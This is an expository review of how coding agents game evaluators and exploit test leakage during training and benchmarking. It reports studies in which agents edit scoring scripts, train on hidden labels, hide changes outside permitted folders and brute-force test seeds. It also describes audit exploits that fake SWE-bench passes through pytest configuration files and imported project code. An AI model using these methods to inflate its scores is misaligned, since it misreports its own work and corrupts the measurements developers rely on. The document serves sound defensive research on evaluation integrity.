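# Defences against evaluator gaming and test leakage when training coding agents

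## How coding agents are scored and how the score can be corrupted

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. Another program usually scores the finished work by running tests on it or computing a statistic such as accuracy. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Grades the Agent?* that these scores matter because companies use them to decide which model to deploy and researchers use them to track progress. Developers also use them to train new models. But the scoring program consists of files and running processes, which coding agents are built to work with, and it often runs on the same machine as the agent. An agent that can alter the program, or find the answers it checks against, can raise its score without doing the task.

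### From workspace to score

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) divides the agent into a language model and a harness. The model only takes in text and returns text. The harness is ordinary code with no learned components. It gives the model the task and a set of tools, carries out any tool calls in the model's reply (such as opening a file or running a command), adds the results to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call. The agent's workspace is the files and running environment it can read or change through tool calls.

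The evaluator is the set of tests, scripts and metric code that turns the agent's work into a score. Other terms for it in papers are "verifier" and "grader". Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses "grader" for the logic that scores some aspect of performance, "trial" for one attempt at a task and "transcript" for the complete record of the attempt.

Many tasks come from real software projects. As Gui describes the procedure, developers take a bug that a public project has already fixed and give the agent the bug report and a copy of the code from before the fix. They also take tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The agent may run the visible tests while working. Hidden tests are used only after it has finished, and if they pass, the evaluator counts the bug as fixed.

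Houlamy and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the evaluator having to run the agent's code to mark most programming tasks. Through that code, the agent can still affect the evaluation after it has finished working. The code can print false results, modify the tests or interfere with the process that collects its output.

### Two meanings of "training"

A score can simply rank the agent against others, which is what a benchmark does. It can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, a method in which a model makes many attempts, receives a number for each, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that behaviour which earned high numbers becomes more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the loop for coding agents. The developers draw a problem with its tests, the agent produces a solution, a sandbox (a closed-off environment) runs the tests, and the reward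 is

r = tests passed / total tests.

An agent that passes six tests out of ten receives a score of 0.6. The algorithm then updates the model, and the process repeats thousands of times with new problems.

The guide lists the absence of reward hacking among the advantages of this scheme, on the grounds that nobody can fool a test suite, "assuming tests are well-written". The claim depends mostly on that assumption. According to *CodeMidas* (2026), which trains coding agents on rewards from generated tests with no learned judge in between, the reliability of such rewards depends on the quality of the tests. The paper also cites earlier findings that test suites had accepted wrong programs. Even good tests are not enough if the agent can edit them or read the expected answers.

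In this literature, "training" can also refer to a coding agent training another model. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a small language model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one graphics processor, and asked them to raise the model's score on the benchmark. The rules forbade training on the benchmark's test data or changing the evaluation code, but some agents trained on the test data anyway. A separate language model checked for violations, and any run it flagged received the score the small model had before the agent trained it.

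When a coding agent trains another model, leaked test data reaches that model but doesn't change the agent. The model's score then overstates how good it is. When the agent itself is being trained, rewarding a shortcut makes the agent more likely to take it again. Gui argues that this has already happened. He thinks frontier models search for existing solutions to hard problems because they learned to do so in training environments that leaked the answers. He infers this from the behaviour of finished models, but that behaviour alone cannot show where they learned it. Both cases can occur together, as when developers use reinforcement learning to reward an agent for the accuracy of a classifier it trains.

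### Tampering, leakage and weak tests

Evaluator gaming means raising the score without doing the intended work. Papers usually call it reward hacking. In November 2025, NIST, the US standards institute, used that term for reinforcement learning and "cheating" for cases where a model exploits a loophole in an evaluation. NIST holds that a solution that violates the evaluator's intent undermines the validity of the measurement, whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule.

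Evaluator tampering means changing how the score is computed or reported. The agent may rewrite the scoring script, or change a tool or settings file that the script relies on. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to supply a formal mathematical proof. The evaluator ran in a separate environment and rebuilt the whole project from scratch, but it used a setting from the agent's submission that switched off part of the proof checker. As a result, an invalid proof received full marks even though nobody had edited the evaluator's own files.

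Test leakage means that the agent, or a model it trains, obtains test inputs, answers or a finished solution that were meant to be unavailable. The answers may be in a readable file, in the project's stored history or on a website. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) distinguish three less direct routes in tasks where an agent trains a model: samples from one source, such as a single user, can end up in both the training and the test data; test samples can have near-duplicates in the training data; and repeated queries to the same evaluator can gradually reveal the labels.

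Weak tests accept wrong work even when nobody has tampered with them. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, give an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to change how Django passes on a database password, which has to be text at that point. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches (sets of code changes) passed without converting the password to text. A new test with a numeric password rejected them. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repair tasks, and reran 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, taken from the thirty leading agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

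This happened because the project's developers had written the original tests to check one particular fix, not to tell every right solution from every wrong one. The 19.78% figure depends on the new tests being fair, since language models wrote them and a test can be too strict as well as too lax. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) uses "weak specification" for tests that check too little and "solution bias" for tests that reject correct work because it differs from the reference solution. Yu and colleagues tried to avoid solution bias by loosening tests tied to details of the original fix.

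The theory behind these distinctions is older than coding agents. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) separates the true reward from the reward an agent observes. It proves that without any assumption about how the two can differ, every agent's worst-case shortfall in true reward is at least half that of the worst possible agent. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides tampering into interference with the reward function and interference with the information that reaches it. It distinguishes both from "gaming", in which the agent exploits the reward function without altering it.

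### A constructed example

Suppose an agent has to train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, and an evaluator in the workspace measures its accuracy on 1,000 test items. The developers look at two figures. The reported metric is the evaluator's score, and the trusted metric is the same score recomputed by code the agent could not change. If an honest agent produces a classifier that gets 820 items right, both figures are 820/1,000 = 0.82.

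Now suppose the agent rewrites the scoring script so that it always prints 0.99. The classifier still gets 820 items right, so the trusted metric is 0.82 while the reported metric is 0.99. The gap of 0.17 reveals the tampering.

In another run, the agent leaves the script alone but finds the test labels in a readable file and adds them to the training data. The classifier memorises nearly all of them and gets 990 items right. The workspace evaluator gives it a score of 0.99, and so does the trusted code when it runs the classifier on the same items. Both scores are correct for these items, but on 1,000 new items the classifier might do no better than the honest classifier.

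| Run | Reported metric | Trusted metric | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Tampered scorer | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| Leaked labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

Comparing the two metrics therefore cannot distinguish the leaked run from an honest run by a very good classifier. Zheng and colleagues found a real example in a task where agents had to identify which telecom records belonged to the same entity. One agent built a method from the data it was given, while another downloaded the hidden labels from the task's public repository and converted them into the required format. Both runs received the same reward, and the submitted files did not record where their contents came from.

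To catch leakage, developers need fresh test items or evidence of how the result was produced. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) log every file that the training program opens and mark those that hold test data. The log can miss files that the program reads through a second program it has started. Atinafu and Cohen do not count a gap between the two metrics as tampering unless the evaluator's code has also changed, because noise or small differences in the data can cause a gap too.

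### Two defences and four questions

A frozen evaluator is one whose scoring code the agent cannot change in a way that affects its score. Developers can make the files read-only, or let the agent edit them and then score its work with a clean copy kept elsewhere. Withheld test data are test inputs, answers or test code that the agent cannot reach while it works. In the example, a frozen evaluator would have stopped only the tampered run, and withholding test data would have stopped only the leaked one. Atinafu and Cohen tested each defence alone and the two combined.

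Prasad and colleagues gave agents a fixed, read-only evaluator but left the correct values for the public test set in the workspace. The instructions forbade the agents from using these values except through the evaluator. Two language models judged the runs, and 57.1% of their verdicts were for reward hacking. Adding a rule against such shortcuts to the prompt lowered the rate by only about six percentage points. The inflated scores collapsed on another dataset that the agents never saw.

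*Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes several defences used together for larger programming tasks. The evaluator rebuilds the program from the agent's source code and runs it under a user account that can neither write the reward file nor read the expected outputs. Before computing the reward, it ends every process the agent has left running. Some of the official test suites are public, so for those tasks the evaluator also runs modified versions whose expected outputs the agent has never seen. In one task, the agent must write an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. An interpreter that ignored every failed check could have passed by running each test program to its end, so the developers included test programs that must stop with an error.

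The value of a defence depends on the threat model, which states what an attacker can do and what the defender takes on trust. Houlamy and colleagues assume that the isolation between environments holds, although they acknowledge that capable agents have escaped from containers, the isolated environments in which most tasks run. They also leave the problem of weak tests to whoever writes each task. Within such limits, four questions apply to any case.

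The proof-checker case shows that a list of what the agent can write must cover the scoring script and everything else the evaluator loads or runs, including the submission itself. Houlamy and colleagues go further and treat the whole environment that runs the agent's code as if the agent controlled it.

What the agent can read matters just as much, and that includes sources outside the workspace. With network access, it can find a published solution. The model may also remember one from training, which file permissions can't prevent.

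An agent may also be an evaluator-aware attacker, which can read the evaluator's code but cannot edit it. Houlamy and colleagues assume the attacker knows everything except the hidden test data and the random numbers used to generate test inputs, because benchmark code is often public and may have been in the model's training data. A defence that fails once the agent has read the evaluator's code depends on secrecy that developers may not be able to keep.

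Experiments also differ in whether the agent searches for holes in the evaluator. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) studies agents that come across exploitable details, such as a metadata file or a scoring script, while exploring their workspace to do the task; their instructions mention neither evaluation nor monitoring. Other experiments use scripted attacks, or agents told to break the evaluator. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that earn a pass without the task being done, means something different in each setting. A low rate among ordinary agents may only mean that few of them tried, and a high rate for a scripted attack shows that a hole exists but not how often an agent would use it. Zheng and colleagues found reward hacking in 69% of 456 human-reviewed runs, but the collection includes attacks that someone had requested, so the figure does not estimate how often agents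 cheat unprompted.

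## An experiment with a frozen evaluator, withheld test data, and both

Atinafu and Cohen's RewardHackingAgents, a benchmark from March 2026, compares a frozen evaluator, withheld test data and the combination of the two on the same tasks. In each task, a coding agent edits the model-training code in a small machine-learning project, and a single test metric, such as accuracy, determines the agent's score. Atinafu and Cohen ran scripted attacks, agents with no attack script, and control runs with no attack.

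### One episode

An episode is one complete run of a task and involves two models. One is the agent, a language model that is either TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, with about 7 billion. The other is the model the agent has to train. Atinafu and Cohen cite methods and data for three common kinds of input: the decision-tree method XGBoost for tables, an image-recognition network for small photographs from the CIFAR collection, and the compact language model DistilBERT for sentences from film reviews.

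Every episode starts in a fresh workspace, so changes from one run cannot carry over into the next. The agent submits its edits as patches, which the benchmark software records. The edited training program then runs while the software logs the files the program opens. The evaluator in the workspace scores the trained model to produce the reported metric. The software also computes the trusted metric with an unmodified copy of the scoring code and compares the two.

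The software detects changes to the evaluator by comparing the evaluator's hash before and after the agent's work. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing a single character in the file gives a different hash. The check therefore detects an edit without anyone having to interpret it, but it cannot distinguish an agent that rewrites the metric from one that corrects a spelling mistake in a comment.

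The file log provides the evidence of leakage. Reading the test labels during training counts as leakage, but reading them during scoring is normal because the evaluator needs them to compute the score.

The software labels each episode using the patches, the hash, the log and the two metrics. It labels tampering and leakage separately, so the results show which one an agent used. If the two metrics differ but the evaluator has not changed, it labels the episode "inconclusive".

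### Four access regimes and the scripted attacks

Atinafu and Cohen repeated the episodes under four regimes, or sets of access rules. Under `mutable`, the agent can edit the evaluator and the training program can read the test data. Under `evalhashlock`, the software checks the evaluator's hash and uses unmodified scoring code, so the evaluator is frozen in the sense of the previous section. Under `train_deny`, the training program cannot open the test data, but the agent can still edit the evaluator. `full_locked` applies both restrictions.

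A scripted attack follows steps the researchers fixed in advance, so its success does not depend on whether a language model thinks of the attack. The scripts covered both tampering and leakage.

| Regime | Scripted tampering | Scripted leakage | Success by either route |
|---|---|---|---|
| mutable | succeeds | succeeds | 100% |
| evalhashlock | blocked | succeeds | 100% |
| train_deny | succeeds | blocked | 100% |
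| full_locked | blocked | blocked | 0% |

The two middle rows show that each defence, used alone, stopped the attack it was built for and had no effect on the other attack. Comparing only an open workspace with a fully protected one would also have shown attack success falling from 100% to 0%, but a developer could have concluded that the hash lock was enough and dropped the restriction on test data to save effort.

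Under full_locked, none of the 120 scripted episodes succeeded with either language model. A count of zero does not prove that the true rate is zero. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, gives a usable upper limit even when no successes occur. For zero successes in n trials the limit is

z² / (n + z²),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With n = 120 this gives 3.84/123.84, or about 3.1%. Pooling the two models gives 240 trials and a limit of about 1.6%.

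These limits assume that the episodes are independent draws from the attacks a developer wants to stop, but scripted attacks fit that assumption poorly. A lock that stops a script once will probably stop it the same way another 119 times. The matching results for TinyLlama and Qwen add little confirmation, because the script supplies the attack, not the language model. The 3% therefore describes only how reliably the locks held against these scripts, and an attack that nobody scripted could still succeed every time.

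The design also makes the 100% and 0% almost inevitable. One script edits the evaluator, which one defence makes useless, and another reads the test data during training, which the other defence forbids. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether the software works as intended. It could have failed if, for instance, the hash check had run before the agent's last edit or the training program had found a second copy of the labels. The result shows that neither happened and that neither restriction accidentally blocks the other route. It is weak evidence about attackers who look for a route that Atinafu and Cohen did not foresee. Later experiments study this by letting an attacker search for new holes after each repair.

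### Why half a defence can be worth nothing

Let t be the chance that tampering succeeds under a given regime, and l the chance that leakage succeeds. An attacker that knows both routes and can choose between them will take the better one, so its chance of success is

max(t, l).

In the open workspace, the maximum is max(1, 1) = 1. Freezing the evaluator alone changes t to 0, but the maximum is still max(0, 1) = 1. Withholding the test data alone also leaves it at max(1, 0) = 1. Only the combined defence lowers it to max(0, 0) = 0. An attacker that can try both routes in one episode does at least as well as the maximum.

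The same reasoning applies when defences are imperfect. Suppose tampering succeeds in 10% of attempts and leakage in 80%. If the evaluator were made perfectly secure, an attacker who can choose either method would still succeed 80% of the time by using the test data. Reducing leakage to 30% would lower the attacker's success rate to 30%. Against such an attacker, strengthening a defence helps only if it is the weakest one.

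An agent that doesn't choose in this way calls for a different sum. If it tries tampering in a share a of its episodes and leakage in a share b, and never both at once, it succeeds in a share

a × t + b × l

of all episodes. For an agent that only ever edits the evaluator, b is 0 and the second term disappears. Freezing the evaluator then stops it completely, while withholding the test data does nothing.

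So the value of a single defence depends on the agent attacking it. Atinafu and Cohen argue that benchmarks should measure both what an agent can do in the worst case and what it tends to do, because the risk depends on both. The distinction is less stable when a developer uses the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, because training makes rewarded shortcuts more frequent and changes the shares a and b. Training can thus turn an agent that knows one route into one that uses whatever route is open. Atinafu and Cohen did not train their models on the scores, so their figures describe the agents' behaviour before any such change.

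An agent can also combine the two routes. Under train_deny, the training program cannot open the test labels, but the evaluator can, and the agent can edit the evaluator. In an episode with several rounds of training and scoring, an altered evaluator could pass the labels to the next round. The restriction on test data is therefore only as strong as the protection of the programs that can still read it. Some later graders avoid this problem by keeping the answers outside the test environment.

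### Agents without a script

The unscripted small models attempted tampering in half of the episodes. Their edits succeeded under mutable and train_deny, but never when the hash lock was in force. The file log recorded no leakage attempts in any regime. In the terms used above, a was 0.5 and b was 0, so the hash lock alone worked as well against these agents as the combined defence.

Atinafu and Cohen write that evaluator locking eliminated the attempts. A lock can make an edit useless, but an agent that doesn't know about the lock has no reason to stop trying. Zero attempts would mean either that the agents noticed the restriction or that the count leaves out refused edits. The difference matters to developers because a refused edit, though harmless to the score, is still evidence of what the agent is inclined to do in a workspace without the lock.

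The rate of one half is also hard to interpret. Each model might have edited the evaluator in about half of its episodes, or one model might have done so in every episode and the other in none. The second explanation is worth considering because the results give the rate as 0.5, and it would always produce exactly one half. If each of the 120 episodes independently had a 50% chance of an edit, exactly 60 would contain one only about 7% of the time. However, the abstract says "about 50%", and the 0.5 may be rounded.

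If each model tampers in half of its runs, tampering looks like a general tendency that varies from run to run. If one model always tampers and the other never does, the result describes only one small model under one set of instructions, and the number of episodes hardly matters. A different pair of models could then have produced an average of 0% or 100%. Telling these cases apart requires the rates for each model and task, not just the overall average.

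The count of attempts is also a poor estimate of how often an agent sets out to cheat, because it includes any edit to the evaluator, whatever its purpose. An agent might change the evaluator to make it accept a new file format, or because it mistook the file for part of the training code. Such mistakes seem likely in a language model with 1.1 billion parameters that has to write working patches. These edits still make the score unreliable, but Prasad and colleagues cite the result as "evaluator manipulation" in about half of the episodes, which suggests more intent than the count can establish.

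The log may show no leakage attempts because these models weren't able to make them. To leak test data in this setting, an agent has to find the file, recognise that it is useful and write training code that uses it. Both models are far less capable than the coding agents of 2026, and they could work only through patches, which gave them fewer options than agents that can run commands freely. The log may also have missed some reads.

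### How stronger agents behave

More capable agents do exploit data. Among the seven agents that Prasad and colleagues tested with a read-only evaluator, the rate of reward hacking ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's rate was low partly because 99 of its 178 judged runs recorded no experiments. Among the other runs, its rate was 46.8%. A hash lock would have made no difference to any of these agents, since they did not need to modify the evaluator.

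These percentages also don't measure intent, because the judges were instructed to include cases where ordinary optimisation led to a solution that scored well on the public test data and failed elsewhere. Of the 681 runs that both judges marked as reward hacking, the agent's own writing identified the shortcut or questioned the method in 404 (59.3%). It explicitly described the method as invalid or doubtful in only 113 (16.6%). The comparison with TinyLlama and Qwen is therefore loose, but it is enough to show that the absence of leakage attempts does not generalise to all coding agents.

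Instructions also change how often agents cheat. Prasad and colleagues ran a small preliminary test with the PostTrainBench tasks. The agent cheated in none of four runs under the original rules, and in four of five runs after they removed four rules that forbade specific kinds of cheating. In several of those runs it trained on the test data. The runs differed in length and in the model under training, so the size of the change is uncertain. In another small comparison, asking the agent to log its experiments reduced cheating from two of three runs to none of three. In the larger study, asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it left the cheating rate almost unchanged, at 56.3% against 55.6% among runs that logged at least one experiment.

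Unlike an instruction, an effective access restriction does not require the developer to know how often the agent would try to get round it. In PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues give the agent internet access, so restricting the files in its workspace would not be enough to withhold a benchmark it could download.

In some settings, strong agents tamper less often than the 50% rate for the two small models would suggest. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and counted skipped checks and answers inferred from stray files as well as tampering. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek-R1 model. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, found attempts to gain score without doing the work in 38 of 2,912 trials by fourteen models, or 1.3%. Language models read every trial, and people checked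 each finding by hand. Argon, which ranked in the middle rather than among the weakest models, had the highest rate, at 5.3%.

*OWE-Bench* also tests the combined defence outside the matched attacks of Atinafu and Cohen. Its evaluator uses its own pristine source tree and checking code, and the agent cannot see how its work will be graded. Tampering never raised a score. One model, Inkling, edited a program that collects patches to hide changes it had made outside the permitted folders. Another, Sol, tried many possible values for the private random seeds behind the hidden tests but did not find the right ones. The agents chose these attacks themselves, so the outcome is more informative than one from a script that always makes the same move.

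However, the number of attempts is small. Even if all 38 had involved tampering, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%, by the same Wilson formula. Eight of the 38 trials earned some reward, and the researchers set their scores to zero. This lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points. Some attempts exploited gaps between what the task asked for and what the evaluator checked, which neither freezing the evaluator nor withholding test data closes.

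### False alarms and running time

A developer who disqualifies runs for tampering needs to know how often the detectors will flag runs without tampering. Atinafu and Cohen found no false positives in the benign controls under any regime. Under the mutable regime, the two metrics differed in 7 of 120 benign episodes with TinyLlama (5.8%) and 4 of 120 with Qwen (3.3%). The software labelled these episodes inconclusive.

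Atinafu and Cohen attribute these gaps to drift, meaning variation unrelated to an attack. No such gap occurred under train_deny, although the evaluator was just as editable there. If both regimes had the same number of control runs and were equally prone to drift, all eleven gaps would fall under mutable about one time in 2,000. The two regimes differ only in access to the test data, and it is not obvious how that access would produce a gap in a harmless run. The cause matters because an agent that corrupts the metric without changing the evaluator's own files would also produce a gap and an unchanged hash. A developer who routinely ignores inconclusive episodes would miss that attack.

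The defences also make runs longer. In benign episodes, the median run was about 2% longer with full_locked than with mutable. With unscripted agents, it was roughly 25% to 31% longer with the hash lock and the combined defence, depending on the language model, while run times with train_deny stayed closer to those with mutable. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the extra time to integrity checks and to computing the trusted metric.

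This explanation does not account for the difference between 2% and 25% or more. If the checks took a fixed number of seconds, benign episodes would have to be about 12 to 16 times as long as the unscripted ones to produce both percentages. An evaluator that only prints a number finishes sooner than one that tests a model, so the open workspace may have been faster partly because some agents had stopped the evaluator from testing the model. The small extra time under train_deny, where tampering still succeeded, fits this but does not prove it, because that regime also omits the evaluator checks.

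In reinforcement learning, the extra time adds up over many thousands of episodes. If every episode took 25% to 31% longer, the same machines would complete about 20% to 24% fewer of them in a given time. The overhead may be a much smaller share of the time for long tasks, because checking a hash takes no longer after ten hours of work than after ten minutes. Recomputing the metric, however, takes longer when the test set is large or the model is slow to run. Results from three small tasks are not enough to estimate the overhead for a large training run.

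### What the combined defence leaves open

Atinafu and Cohen name several routes that full_locked does not cover. One is through subprocesses, the further programs that a training program can start, because the file log does not record which files they open. Atinafu and Cohen propose running the code in a sandbox or recording file access in the operating system, which handles file requests from every program. Without one of these changes, an empty log shows only that the main process opened no forbidden file. A developer who rewarded agents for an empty log could teach them to read forbidden files in ways the log does not record.

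The hash covers the evaluator's code, but a score also depends on settings, installed libraries and saved files, which Atinafu and Cohen group together as dependencies. Changing one of these can alter the metric while the hash stays the same, as happened with the proof checker in the previous section. As a remedy, they suggest checking the integrity of the wider environment and attaching a verifiable record to each reported number of where it came from. Checking more files broadens the defence but also makes it more likely to reject a harmless change, such as the installation of a library the agent needed.

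The two restrictions also don't prevent an agent from poisoning the training data, because it can alter the examples the model learns from without reading the test data or touching the evaluator. They don't help if the agent escapes from its workspace into the operating system either, because the locks and the log both depend on that system.

Training data can also contain leakage from the start. In one of Prasad and colleagues' tasks, the agent must predict a number for records that come from many sources, such as individual users. Each source contributes four records to the training data and one to the public test data. The number is the sum of a part that the agent can learn from the record's features, an offset shared by all records from the same source, and random noise. These account for about 40%, 40% and 20% of the variance, a measure of how widely the numbers spread.

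A model that learned the first part perfectly but didn't exploit the leak would still miss the offset and the noise, which together make up 60% of the variance. Its typical error would be √0.6, or about 0.77 standard deviations. An agent can do better by averaging the four training values from the same source. The average contains the offset, and averaging cuts the noise in those values to a quarter, or 5% of the variance. The remaining error comes from that 5% and the 20% from noise in the test record, so the typical error falls to √0.25, or 0.5. New sources have no training values to average, so the advantage disappears on their records.

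The agent can do this without opening the test data. Under full_locked the evaluator's hash would match, the log would be clean and the reported metric would equal the trusted one. The judges nevertheless classified 82.5% of the runs on this task as reward hacking. Whether every such agent did something wrong is debatable, since using a source's earlier records is a sensible method when the same sources will appear again. The public score is misleading only if the developer wants a model for new sources. Prasad and colleagues revealed the gap between the public score and performance on new sources by scoring the solutions on separate data that contained only new sources. A developer who relies on locks alone would first have to split the data so that no source appeared in both the training and test sets.

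Atinafu and Cohen also list attacks through cached or serialised files, which store a program's data for later use. The evaluator may have to load such a file to obtain the agent's trained model, and some formats can contain code that runs when the file is loaded. The agent's code would then run in the same process as the frozen scoring code. Keeping the evaluator's files unchanged does not prevent this, because the code is in the work that the agent submits for evaluation.

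## SWE-bench and the frozen test suite that runs the agent's code

SWE-bench, a widely used collection of bug-repair tasks, restores the original test files before running them. An agent can still get a full score without fixing any bugs, because the program that runs those files also runs the agent's code.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Each task comes with two lists of tests, which SWE-bench labels "fail to pass" and "pass to pass". Fail-to-pass tests fail because of the bug. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and must keep passing, which catches patches that fix one thing and break another.

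The SWE-bench documentation describes five grading steps. The software prepares a container for the task, applies the agent's patch to the project, runs the project's tests, checks whether the patch resolved the issue and compiles a report. SWE-bench moved this procedure into containers in June 2024. The containers isolate tasks from one another, but the agent's patch and the tests that grade it share a container.

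The software also restores the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the bug, so an agent would gain nothing by weakening a check in one of those files.

The tests print their results as they run, and SWE-bench saves everything they print in a text file. Grading code then searches that text for the required tests. If F is the set of fail-to-pass tests, P the set of pass-to-pass tests and R the set of tests that the text reports as passed, the task counts as resolved when

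F ∪ P ⊆ R.

A task with 2 fail-to-pass tests and 40 pass-to-pass tests counts as solved only if the test output reports all 42 as passed. This rule checks only the printed results, so it is no more reliable than the program that printed them.

### What restoring the files leaves open

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, point out that SWE-bench restores only the listed test files, so a new file in the agent's patch stays in place. Many Python projects run their tests with the pytest program, which automatically loads certain configuration files it finds in the project. Developers use these files to adjust how tests run and how results appear, so code in them can change a reported result. Wang and colleagues wrote a nine-line configuration file that made SWE-bench Verified count all 500 tasks as resolved. The file did not alter any tests, so a hash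 of the test files, like the one Atinafu and Cohen used for their evaluator, would still have matched.

Banning such configuration files does not solve the problem, because the tests must still import the agent's code. That code usually runs in the same process as pytest, with the same permissions, and can interfere with what pytest prints. The grading code therefore relies on output from a process that has already run the agent's code.

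### An audit of ten benchmarks

Wang and colleagues reviewed earlier incidents of reward hacking, including one in which a model copied fixes from a project's stored history, and sorted the causes into eight patterns. They then built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent (Claude Code, in their experiments) to look for these patterns in a benchmark's code.

The auditing agent first maps how the benchmark computes its scores and where the evaluator handles material that an agent under test could have influenced. It then checks for each pattern, with help from conventional tools that search code for risky constructions, and records how severe each flaw is and which tasks it affects. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it and revises it until the score stops rising. The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way, without altering it beforehand, and may use only the information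 and actions available to a model during a normal run.

| Flaw pattern | What goes wrong | Benchmarks with this as a major flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the evaluator share an environment or a process | 4 |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solutions | 2 |
| Code execution in the evaluator | The evaluator runs material from the agent as code | 2 |
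| Manipulated judge | A language model that scores the work can take the agent's text as instructions | 0 |
| Weak string matching | The scorer accepts answers that merely contain the right words | 1 |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | Some route through the scoring code gives credit without a proper check | 1 |
| Trust in untrusted output | The evaluator accepts results that the agent could have written | 4 |
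| Excessive permissions | The agent has rights that the task does not require | 0 |

The last column adds up to 14 because four of the ten benchmarks had two major flaws. BenchJack found 219 flaws in total, most of which affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The number of flaws is therefore a poor guide to how much of a benchmark an agent could fake. Isolation failures were relatively few, but they tended to expose every task.

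The exploits reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving the tasks. On AgentBench, which has five types of task, the exploit worked on only one.

Wang and colleagues did not show that frontier models use these exploits in normal runs, and they acknowledge that models might find some of them hard to build. They cite findings from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as evidence that models sometimes attack graders unprompted. METR observed reward hacking by o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in more than 30% of runs, including by altering code while it was running.

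The BenchJack exploit's score of 812 out of 812 on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, depends on a generous reading of the audit's rules. A language model judges some of WebArena's answers, and the exploit's stand-in for the model under test also supplied the judge's replies. A model taking the benchmark would not normally control its judge, so the score may overstate what such a model could obtain.

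Low exploit scores can also mislead, by making an evaluator look stronger than it is. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an earlier audit by the same team, in which the exploit scored 73% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computing tasks. BenchJack's later exploit scored 100%. Unless OSWorld's evaluator had become weaker in the meantime, the earlier exploit scored lower because of its own limits.

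### Repairs and redesigns

Wang and colleagues next had a coding agent repair each benchmark. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones when run again on the repaired versions.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks faked before repair | Tasks faked after one repair round |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | Long software projects | 17 of 17 (100%) | 17 of 17 (100%) |
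| MLE-bench | Machine-learning competitions | 74 of 75 (99%) | 74 of 75 (99%) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 241 of 241 (100%) | 228 of 241 (95%) |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 79 of 88 (90%) | 79 of 88 (90%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Bug repair | 500 of 500 (100%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| NetArena | Network management | 5,000 of 5,030 (99%) | 3,487 of 5,030 (69%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | Longer software tasks | 731 of 731 (100%) | 171 of 731 (23%) |
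| AgentBench | Mixed | 300 of 903 (33%) | 135 of 903 (15%) |
| OSWorld | Desktop computing | 369 of 369 (100%) | 29 of 369 (8%) |
| WebArena | Websites | 812 of 812 (100%) | 52 of 812 (6%) |

SkillsBench has the same figure in both columns because the exploit missed nine tasks both before and after the repair. It missed the first nine because the container software failed, and the later nine because the repair had secured them.

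The repair for SWE-bench Verified rejected any patch that touched the configuration files pytest loads and required the reported test names to have the proper form. The new exploit placed its code in an ordinary part of the project that the tests import, and faked passes on 400 tasks. The repair may also reject some genuine fixes, because it blocks changes to several general settings files that those fixes would need to edit.

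Terminal-Bench's repaired evaluator put a secret random marker before and after the genuine test output so that it could ignore anything printed elsewhere. However, the agent had full administrative control of the container where the tests later ran, including the system programs that ran them, so the false results appeared between the markers.

Such failures led Wang and colleagues to call these flaws "design choices to be undone". As long as the agent's code runs in the same place as the evaluator and with the same permissions, the agent can replace or avoid any code that a repair adds. The best predictor of whether a repair held was whether the data the grader reads came from a user account, process or container separate from the agent's. Wang and colleagues recommend redesigning benchmarks that lack this separation, for example by running the tests in a container that the agent never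 had access to.

SWE-bench Pro could be partly repaired because its design allows some separation. The repair made the workspace read-only, cut off the network and moved the code that reads the test results out of the container. BenchJack could still fake 171 of the 731 tasks (23%). All 171 were among the 266 Python tasks, so the exploit still worked on 64% of those. It worked on none of the 465 tasks in other languages, partly because it relied on pytest.

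Wang and colleagues kept attacking and repairing SWE-bench Pro, AgentBench, OSWorld and WebArena, the four benchmarks where the first repair had cut the faked share by more than half. Within three rounds, the share fell below 10% on all four and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena. The abstract describes a drop from near 100%, which is true of three of the benchmarks, but AgentBench started at 33%. Claude Code both attacked and repaired the benchmarks, so a share of zero means only that it found no further exploits.

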